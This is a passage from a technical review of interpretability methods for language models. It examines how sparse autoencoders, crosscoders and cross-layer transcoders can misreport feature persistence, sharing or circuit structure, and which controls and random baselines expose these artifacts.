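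Removing the closest predecessor switched off the later feature more often than removing a random one of the five closest. This supports the ranking, but the result would be the same if both dictionaries had learned a single direction that doesn't change between the layers.

### Names that persist and genes that do not

In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Balcells and colleagues used, feature turnover was highest in the later layers when measured by correlation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares decoder cosines instead and reports the highest turnover between layers 0 and 1. At a lenient threshold of 0.3, 86.8% of layer 0's features had no match at layer 1. Only 16.0% of layer 1's features had none at layer 2, and 60–70% of features persisted between later layers.

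The different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. The first layer may also rotate the directions of many features while leaving them active on the same tokens, as in the "blue" example. The panic feature may be one such case, since its activations at layers 0 and 1 had a correlation of 0.97.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether features that keep their direction keep their meaning. They scored each pair of features by how many standard deviations the similarity of their directions was from the average for random pairs. They used a language model to measure how similar the pair's written explanations were. The similarity of the explanations averaged 0.682 for pairs with scores above 50 and 0.157 for pairs with scores below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

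The strongest matches were mostly features for a single token, often a name such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott". A feature that responds to one name is easy to describe the same way twice, so the result may not extend to abstract features. The paper also seems to use "single-token" more loosely here than elsewhere, since the examples come from layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, where its strict definition finds only two such features per layer.

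Features persisted across layers much less often in models trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries on two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. In Geneformer, only 2–3% of features at any layer matched one at the adjacent layer by decoder similarity. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 10 had one at layer 8, and none had one past layer 11.

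The few longer-lasting features were also the least likely to match known biological categories. The match rate was 59.6% for short-lived features from layer 0 and 3.7% for those that lasted four to ten layers. Kendiukhov concludes that the network rebuilds its biological content at every layer.

Limited training data could explain much of this turnover. Each Geneformer dictionary was trained on only one million activations. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a dictionary on five million tokens of text, only 2% of its features matched those of a fully trained dictionary for the same layer. The two studies use different models and matching criteria, but a match rate of 2–3% between layers is hard to interpret without the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer. Kendiukhov also reports cross-layer "information highways" at rates of 63% to 99.8%, so low decoder similarity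 does not mean that features at different layers are unrelated.

### The same-layer control

The essential control is to train two dictionaries on the same layer with different seeds and apply the same matching rule. Suppose the same-layer dictionaries share 60% of their features, while dictionaries for two adjacent layers share 48%. Since 40% of features would have had no match even if the layers were identical, changes made by the network can't account for all of the 52% unmatched between adjacent layers.

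The remaining difference is 12 percentage points. To turn it into an estimate of change, suppose that a feature matches at the next layer only if two things happen: the network keeps the variable, with probability p, and the second training run finds it again, with probability 0.60. If these are independent,

0.60 × p = 0.48

so p is 0.80, and the network changed about 20% of the variables.

That figure assumes independence. The control can't show whether the network changed the variables behind the 40% of features that don't recur even on one layer. If the network kept all of those variables, it changed only 12% of the total. If it changed all of them, the figure could be as high as 52%, but the missing matches would not be evidence of that.

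The comparison relies on several other assumptions:

- **The settings match.** This includes width, training text and L0.
- **Each layer has its own baseline.** Sharing rates vary with depth, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2.
- **The seeds are independent across layers too.** A shared starting point, as in Gemma Scope, may produce extra matches, although Balagansky and colleagues found that it did not keep the features in the same order.
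- **The matching rule can follow a variable.** With decoder cosines, a variable that turns far enough counts as changed. Repeating the comparison with activation correlations would help separate a change of direction from a change in when the variable is present.

Two seeds also give only one estimate of the baseline. Training five dictionaries at each layer would give 10 same-layer pairs per layer and 25 cross-layer pairs, enough to see how much the rates vary. An artifact that recurs in every run would still count as a persistent feature.

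No published study appears to have run the full comparison, both within and between layers. Researchers who rely on published dictionaries usually have only one run per layer at a given setting. Paulo and Belrose provide the same-layer half. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several seeds at three layers of GPT-2 but measured recurrence only within each layer. Delisle and Tan used a related control for crosscoders, pairing layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B with an identical copy of itself as well as with layer 16. Any feature exclusive to one copy would have to be an artifact, but this control does not measure how two separate dictionaries differ.

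### Matches by chance

Some features may match by chance, particularly if each is paired with the closest of thousands of candidates. Among 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely by chance if directions are random. Real decoder directions cluster, so the random rotation that Lim and colleagues used is a better, though imperfect, baseline.

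The baseline has to use the same search as the real comparison. The cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even identical directions would score only 28 standard deviations above the average. Cho and colleagues report scores above 50, which must come from a baseline with a smaller standard deviation, perhaps one that takes the best match from many random vectors.

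To estimate how strongly features would correlate by chance, researchers can shift one dictionary's activations along the text, which keeps each feature's frequency but breaks its link to particular tokens. For written explanations, they can estimate chance similarity by pairing features at random, since unrelated explanations may still be somewhat similar, especially when both are vague.

The correction is simple if each feature without a true counterpart has the same probability c of an accidental match:

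true match rate = (observed rate − c) / (1 − c)

If c is 5%, the observed rates of 60% and 48% become about 58% and 45%. The estimate of p falls from 0.80 to 0.78, so the network would have changed 22% of the variables instead of 20%.

### Features that form gradually

All these methods assume that a feature is either present at a layer or absent from it. But several layers may build a variable together, each adding a part. There are many more ways to spread a computation over several layers than to complete it in one, and training doesn't require the network to finish a variable before the next layer begins. A feature built up this way may have no definite layer at which it appears.

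Suppose four consecutive layers each add one of four perpendicular unit vectors, a, b, c and d, whenever a variable is present.

| After layer | Direction so far | Cosine with the previous direction | Cosine with the finished direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | a + b | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | a + b + c | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 4 | a + b + c + d | 0.87 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.7, every direction matches the one before it, so the feature seems to have existed since layer 1. Comparing each direction with the finished one instead puts the feature's first appearance at layer 2, or at layer 3 if the threshold is 0.8. If later layers use only the complete sum, layer 4 also has a good case. The example shows why a chain of close matches can connect directions that are far apart. Balagansky and colleagues found that chaining matches worked for nearby layers but became less accurate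 over longer distances.

When features form gradually across layers, dictionaries also have to reconstruct the unfinished directions. A dictionary feature for a + b may accurately describe the activations at layer 2 but still be an artifact, because no part of the network uses that sum.

Some variables appear abruptly, as massive activations do at layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B. Averaging over many tokens can also make sharp changes look gradual. The drifting directions and gradually rising norms that Lindsey and colleagues found in crosscoders are therefore compatible with gradual formation but don't establish it. Following individual tokens would help distinguish gradual formation from abrupt formation.

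A third reply is to replace "where does it appear?" with a question that researchers can answer by measurement. They can find the first layer at which a linear probe predicts the variable with a chosen accuracy, or the first layer whose output depends on the variable. These may be different layers, since information can be readable before the network uses it. The layer found with the probe also depends on the chosen accuracy, because a variable can become easier to read gradually.

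To test how precisely dictionaries locate the layer where a feature first appears, a researcher can train them with several seeds at every layer and record the first layer at which each run finds the feature. If the runs agree, the result is at least consistent across seeds. If the runs differ by several layers, the result from any single set of dictionaries depends partly on its seeds.

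## False sharing and skipped steps in jointly trained dictionaries

A jointly trained dictionary needs no matching rule, because training determines whether a feature belongs to one layer or several. That assignment therefore depends on the loss as well as the network. A crosscoder can assign a variable to one layer when both layers contain it, or combine two largely unrelated variables into one feature. If features can also write to later layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder, the dictionary may skip a step of the computation and still reconstruct every layer.

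### How a shared variable comes to look exclusive

The best evidence of false exclusivity comes from a comparison of two models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the same model further trained on conversations. They examined "chat-only" features, whose decoder direction is at most a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model. Researchers had interpreted these features as concepts introduced by chat training. Minder and colleagues found two ways a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when the base model also has it.

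In complete shrinkage, the penalty deletes a direction that is weak but real. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base model, and one feature is active on exactly the tokens where it occurs. Let C and B be the lengths of the feature's contributions to the two reconstructions. With the summed decoder norms, the loss on each of these tokens is

(1 − C)² + (s − B)² + λ(C + B)

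The loss is lowest when the feature contributes C = 1 − λ/2 to the chat model and B = s − λ/2 to the base model, or B = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.6 and s = 0.25, the feature contributes 0.7 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. It counts as chat-only, although the base model contains the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength, and that quarter becomes reconstruction error. The concatenated norm would shrink both contributions by the same proportion in this example, keeping their ratio at 0.25.

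In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature), the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses a different feature for each. Suppose the concept has the same direction in both models and is present in both on some tokens and in only one on others. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared feature, a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. It can also reconstruct the concept with just the base-only and chat-only features, using each for its own model on every token where the concept is present in that model. The table leaves out λ and sets every activation to 1.

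| Where the concept is present | L1 penalty, three features | L1 penalty, two features | Active features, three | Active features, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 loss is the same for both versions, and the two-feature version frees a dictionary feature for something else. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favours the three-feature version if the dictionary has room for it. It also does not penalise the length of a decoder direction, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

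### Latent scaling

To detect false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues measure how well a feature's chat direction explains the base model's activations. They call this latent scaling. It finds the multiplier β that minimises

sum over tokens of ‖β·z(j)·d(chat, j) − h(base)‖²

which has the solution

β(base) = sum of z(j)·[d(chat, j)·h(base)] / (‖d(chat, j)‖² · sum of z(j)²)

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β(chat), and the score is the ratio

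ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A score near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a score near 1 means both models contain it equally. If the feature and the concept are each either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept occurs. For example, if the base model represents a concept at half strength on 40% of those tokens, and the chat model represents it at full strength on all of them, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

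Replacing the activations in this formula with other quantities distinguishes the two failures. When the reconstruction error (calculated without the feature's own contribution) replaces the activations, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. This ratio is 0.25 in the example above. When the reconstruction replaces them, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other features have already supplied the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as genuine if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

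They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13, both with about 100 active features per token. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine above 0.9, as expected from decoupling. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so not all of them are redundant. L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differed in the same way on two Llama models.

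The researchers also checked whether chat-only features affect the chat model's behaviour. From each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features whose decoder norms leaned most towards the chat model and ranked them by that lean. They added the chat contributions of a set of these features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with that of the intact chat model. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token predictions are identical. Near the start of a response, adding the upper half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead picked out the useful ones almost as well as decoder norms did for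 BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had learned much the same information, but its decoder norms did not identify which features held it.

### From two models to two layers

Both mechanisms require only two sets of activations and a penalty, so the argument also applies to adjacent layers. If layer l+1 amplifies a variable from 0.25 to 1, shrinkage can make it look as if that layer created the variable. If a layer preserves a variable on most tokens but erases it and writes it again on others, decoupling can give each layer its own feature. One feature would then seem to end and another to begin, even on tokens where the layer preserved the variable.

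The failure rates measured on base and chat models don't carry over to adjacent layers. A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so most concepts probably keep their directions, whereas directions drift from layer to layer. This drift also makes latent scaling a weaker test, because it checks for one layer's direction in the other layer. If a variable keeps its strength but its direction rotates by 60° between the layers, its score is 0.5. At 90° the score is 0, and a variable present in both layers would be misclassified as exclusive to one. A version for layers would have to fit a new direction as well as a new length, and compare the fit with that of unrelated features.

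Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with 8,192 features each on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They found no exclusive features with the concatenated norm or with TopK. With a ReLU crosscoder and the summed norm, the result depended heavily on the penalty weight.

| λ | Active features per token | Exclusive to layer 12 | Exclusive to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,707.5 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
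| 0.003 | 619.5 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| 0.010 | 62.9 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

All three rows describe the same activations, so a researcher could report that either 28% or 1% of features belong to a single layer, depending on λ. Some of the layer 16 features may be genuine, since four more layers have added to the stream by then. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it should make exclusive features more common as λ rises. At the lowest λ, though, the crosscoder uses more features per token than either layer has dimensions, so it is hardly sparse. Each figure also comes from a single seed.

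Delisle and Tan ran a control with two identical copies of layer 12, where any exclusive feature must be an artifact, and found none with any of the three versions. This check is useful but easy to pass. Every variable has the same strength in both copies, so shrinkage affects both equally, and it occurs on the same tokens, so splitting it wastes a feature. They also found no exclusive features when they doubled the component along the dominant direction (PC1) in one copy. That test is mild too, because a feature counts as exclusive only if one decoder direction is more than nine times as long as the other. A harder test would reduce a known direction to a tenth of its strength in one copy, or delete it on some tokens, and check whether the crosscoder produces an exclusive feature.

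Joint training did not make the most important features repeatable either. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them increased the reconstruction error. For layers 12 and 16, only 2.7% of the top 50 recurred across seeds, compared with 72.7% of the whole dictionary. Removing each layer's first principal component (PC1) beforehand raised the top-50 rate to 93.0%, while removing a random direction left it at 3.3%. Without PC1 removal, the top-50 rate was only 2.7% even on two identical copies of layer 12. A list of a crosscoder's most important shared features is therefore of little use until researchers account for massive activations.

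### When training imposes sameness

The opposite error is false sharing. A crosscoder can merge a variable v that a layer erases with the variable t that replaces it, since it then needs one activation instead of two. BatchTopK also makes false sharing more likely, because it ranks features by their combined contribution to both inputs. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, takes priority over a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model and does nothing in the other.

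Selecting the top features separately for each model was meant to remove the bias towards sharing. It gave the crosscoder more chat-only features, but no more genuine ones, and decoupling also increased. The bias seems to help protect BatchTopK from false exclusivity.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report possible false sharing in trained networks. They compared an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared because their decoder norms were similar in both models, even though each feature's two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard loss overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

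The cosines do not fully support that conclusion. The researchers trained the two models separately, so the same concept could easily have unrelated directions in them, and a correct shared feature would then also have a cosine near zero. In their improved crosscoder, some features had fixed, identical decoder directions for both models, so their cosine was always 1. Neither value shows whether the models represent the same variable. Cosines are more informative between layers of one network, because the residual stream carries directions forward, but a variable's direction can still change between layers.

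One way to measure imposed sameness is to train a crosscoder on pairs that do not belong together:

1. Record the activations at layers l and l+1 on the same text.
2. Train one crosscoder on the true pairs.
3. Shuffle the tokens at layer l+1, so that each activation at layer l has a partner from an unrelated token.
4. Train a second crosscoder on the shuffled pairs with the same settings.
5. Compare the share of features that have substantial decoder norms at both layers.

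Shuffling removes the correspondence between the layers but leaves each layer otherwise unchanged. Two independent variables that each occur on 1% of tokens coincide on only one token in ten thousand. Merging them into one feature would cause an error almost every time that feature is active, so few shared features should remain after shuffling. If 60% of features look shared on true pairs and 15% still do on shuffled pairs, training can produce at least some of the apparent sharing without any correspondence between the layers.

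The result depends on the type of shuffle. Massive activations often occur at the first token, so shuffling across all positions breaks a connection that shuffling within each position would keep. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same word would show how much of the sharing comes from the word alone.

The control cannot detect the merger of v and t, because those variables occur on the same tokens and shuffling separates them. It also does not work for a multi-layer sparse autoencoder, which trains on each activation separately and never uses the pairing. For that kind of autoencoder, a researcher could instead apply a random rotation to one layer's activations before training. The layers would then have no directions in common, so any dictionary feature active at both would be suspect.

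It is unclear whether anyone has published the shuffled control for crosscoders. Delisle and Tan used the same tokens on both sides of every pair, as did Minder and colleagues.

### A circuit with two steps and a dictionary with one

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the order of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a tiny network whose circuit the researchers built by hand. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

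n₁ = max(0, a − b − 1)

n₂ = max(0, b − a − 1)

n₃ = max(0, c − d − 1)

n₄ = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, n₁ is 1, and for every other combination of a and b it is 0. So n₁ + n₂ is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and n₃ + n₄ does the same for c and d. The second MLP has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

y = max(0, n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

The true circuit therefore has two steps, from the inputs to the XORs and from the XORs to the answer. But there are only 16 possible inputs, and the answer is true for just four of them, so a dictionary can look it up. For instance, the feature

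max(0, a − b + c − d − 3)

equals 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. Four features of this kind, one for each true case, are enough to give y exactly. All four read the original inputs and none of them uses an XOR.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it learned this kind of shortcut and reconstructed both MLPs perfectly with about two active features at the first layer and none at the second. Only eight features were ever active. Four activated on the true cases and wrote the XOR values and the answer at once, while the other four activated on a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but the second-layer transcoder read the XORs, as the network does. Deleting the network's second-layer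 neuron removes the answer, yet a diagram based on the cross-layer transcoder has no feature at that layer.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

The shortcut lowers the loss because an already active feature can write to another layer with very little added penalty. The penalty described earlier is λ·tanh(C·‖D‖·z), where ‖D‖ is the norm of all the feature's decoder directions together. The table compares the penalty, without λ, for writing a vector of length 1 to one layer and to two.

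| Arrangement | C·z = 1 | C·z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, one layer | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| One feature, two layers, concatenated norm | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| One feature, two layers, summed norms | 0.96 | 1.000 |
| Two features, one layer each | 1.52 | 1.990 |

Once the tanh penalty has levelled off, a feature can write to a second layer with almost no added penalty, while a new feature adds as much penalty as the first. With TopK, the additional decoder direction doesn't count toward the sparsity limit at all. However, a shallow shortcut usually needs many more features than the real circuit, because it has to list cases instead of combining intermediate results. How far training favors the shortcut in a language model is therefore an empirical question.

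The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at each. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Active features were spread much more evenly across the per-layer transcoders, even though they were trained together on one combined loss. Something about writing across layers therefore moves features towards the start of the network, though a variable that really forms early and persists would have the same effect.

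One study of Gemma 2 2B traced the network's top prediction back to its contributing features for several dozen prompts. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the network. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so differences in their settings may explain part of the gap.

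Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had late features for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. On this evidence, the network combines general grammar with some memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its diagram ran almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if the network had only memorised the text.

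The steering results make the grammatical account more plausible, at least for the verb features. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the network might use a lookup. In that case, the intermediate steps in the ordinary transcoders would be artifacts.

### Does a wrong route matter?

One reader of an early account of this work pointed out that a single MLP could compute the toy function, and asked why it matters which circuit the dictionary shows. The researchers replied that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to explain how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one dictionary had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss rewards missing such features, and that more case studies were under way.

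Another reader wanted to see the shortcut fail on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that an incorrect circuit matters only if it leads to incorrect predictions. The researchers liked the test but held that a circuit can be incorrect even if all its predictions are correct, since two procedures for multiplying numbers can give the same answer for every input and still be different.

The lookup features above can be tested by hand. On the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the network has n₁ = 2 and the other three neurons at 0, so y = 1, but all four lookup features are 0 and the shortcut predicts y = 0. The shortcut makes this error even though it is exact on all 16 training inputs. The trained dictionary's weights may differ from these, so its errors may occur on different inputs, but perfect reconstruction on the training data does not prevent them.

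### Transcoders for a single layer can invent mechanisms too

Per-layer transcoders are not a safe reference either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with one layer that computes the absolute value of each input. Two neurons per input are enough:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one data point, p, which is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that was active on p and output all of p at once, even though the network does not treat p differently from other inputs. The feature exists because one activation incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The transcoder was more likely to learn it when p was repeated more often and when the sparsity penalty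 was stronger.

It is the "blue circle" composite again, but now as a claim about a computation. The difference shows up in the derivatives. In the network, the first output depends only on the first input. Suppose the invented feature is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. It gives the right answer at p, but now changing the second input also changes the first output. The correct table of derivatives for these three positions has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while this feature produces nine 1s.

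Olah therefore added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's derivatives and the transcoder's:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Here J is the Jacobian, or table of derivatives. Calculating it in full would take too much compute for a real model, but comparing the two Jacobians along random directions gives the same penalty on average. This penalty makes the connections between dictionaries resemble the network's, whereas the one in Jacobian sparse autoencoders makes them sparse. In the toy model, the penalty removed the feature for p, although some of the remaining features were still slightly rotated.

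Olah describes the work as very preliminary and mentions two difficulties. A transcoder could imitate the right derivatives with features that have large weights but are barely active. Also, if a network stores variables in superposition, its derivatives contain some interference that a good dictionary should not copy.

The same penalty might discourage skipped steps. In the XOR network, when the answer is true, the derivative of y with respect to each of the four XOR neurons is 1. The cross-layer transcoder has no active second-layer features, so its prediction of y does not change with those neurons. Comparing derivatives with respect to the second MLP's input would reveal the missing step. However, Olah tested only a single layer.

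### Changes to cross-layer transcoders

The researchers behind the XOR network thought the most promising remedy was to sum the decoder norms in the penalty instead of concatenating them. They had not tried it, but a reader who did so when training cross-layer transcoders on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. The table of penalties suggests that if the summed norms are still inside tanh, the second layer adds almost nothing to the penalty once tanh has levelled off. Summing might work better outside tanh, but a penalty proportional to the norms would bring back shrinkage.

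Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. This would stop a feature at the start of the network from writing directly to the end, and would also reduce the compute needed for training. It would not prevent skips across two adjacent layers, because they always fall within the same window. Preventing those would require features that each write to a single layer, as in an ordinary transcoder.

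Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, try to improve reconstruction by changing how active features are divided among layers. For each token, they keep the 360 highest-scoring features across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, instead of ten at every layer. This reduced the average fraction of variance unexplained from 27.64% to 27.07%. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 features, which makes sense because they are the hardest to reconstruct. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low error would justify, and the last layer received 0.9.

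Zhuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty, so they supply part of the last layers' output. The scoring rule may add to the effect because it multiplies a feature's activation by the norm of its concatenated decoder directions. A first-layer feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 36 layers scores six times as high as an equally active last-layer feature that writes one such vector. A joint budget may therefore improve reconstruction while making it harder to reduce skipped steps.

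## Comparing the dictionary with random models and random dictionaries

A dictionary feature can recur across seeds, match a feature at the next layer and have a clear description even if it doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Words repeat in the text, and the residual stream carries information about them forward even in an untrained network. Two baselines help measure how much of a result would appear without learning.

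| Baseline | What is random | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The network's weights, while the dictionary trains normally | The text, the architecture and the dictionary's training are enough to produce the score |
| Random dictionary | The dictionary's directions or activation patterns, while the network is a trained one | The score doesn't require the dictionary to learn features |

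### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones:

- models in which Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, replaced every weight matrix
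- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- Pythia's own starting weights, from before any training

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of every token.

The main score measured how well people might be able to describe the features. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activate the feature. Random and trained models had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The gap between random and trained models was clearer in the smallest model and narrowed in larger ones. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions also often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones. The replacement score isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly whether or not a reconstruction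 replaces its activations.

Description scores were also insensitive to reconstruction quality. On Pythia-1B, a dictionary with only two features per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its features were about as easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate a feature. Let p(t) be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest examples. The entropy is

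H = −sum over t of p(t)·log₂ p(t)

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise.

They propose entropy as a rough proxy for how abstract a feature is. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since the control's features had consistently high entropy but made no sense. In Pythia-6.9B, however, some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and good description scores. In the random models, descriptions got worse as entropy rose.

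### Token structure without learning

A random network can yield interpretable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Suppose an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and the entries of z are their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a random MLP can make its input easier to encode sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

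Even in a random network, the residual stream can keep the activation for a word such as "tasks" similar between adjacent layers. Dictionaries trained on the two layers could then easily contain matching "tasks" features, although no layer has learned anything.

The most common reply to the random-network result relies on single-token features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that single-token features also explain the similar scores, because a feature that responds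 to one word is the easiest kind to predict.

The published examples fit this explanation. Random versions of Pythia-6.9B had features for "trainers", "papers" and "small". One feature at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in its strongest examples, but its automatic description was about people or entities with possessions or authority. A researcher who matches features by their descriptions could therefore mistake a repeated word for an abstract concept that persists between layers.

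In trained models, token structure probably explains less at later layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features in five models and reports that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0.

Similar scores for both networks also don't mean that the features are false. A random network's activations differ between "tasks" and other words, so a "tasks" feature describes them correctly, and a trained network may use that information. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary has found learned computation.

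### Dictionaries that miss the true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests dictionaries on artificial activations whose true directions are known. The researchers built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions present in each activation. They then trained four kinds of dictionary (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with the correct width and L0.

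When all the true directions were equally common, the TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. The other three dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine above 0.8. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

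The test leaves out correlations between features, which Korznikov and colleagues expect would make recovery even harder. But it also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 on a readout of any one of them. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 160 random directions would produce interference of about 0.26. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models.

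### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted dictionaries alongside an ordinary one:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the dictionary learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

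They used three measures besides reconstruction. Interpretability is the accuracy of predictions made from automatic descriptions. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few features can classify text. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the network place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it gives for Paris.

The best restricted dictionary scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. These scores come from the best restricted dictionary on each measure, and no single restricted dictionary did this well on all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

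| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained dictionary was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered three layers and two models. It was significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 comparisons and on causal editing in 20. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match the trained dictionary, but the gaps are small given how much of each baseline is random.

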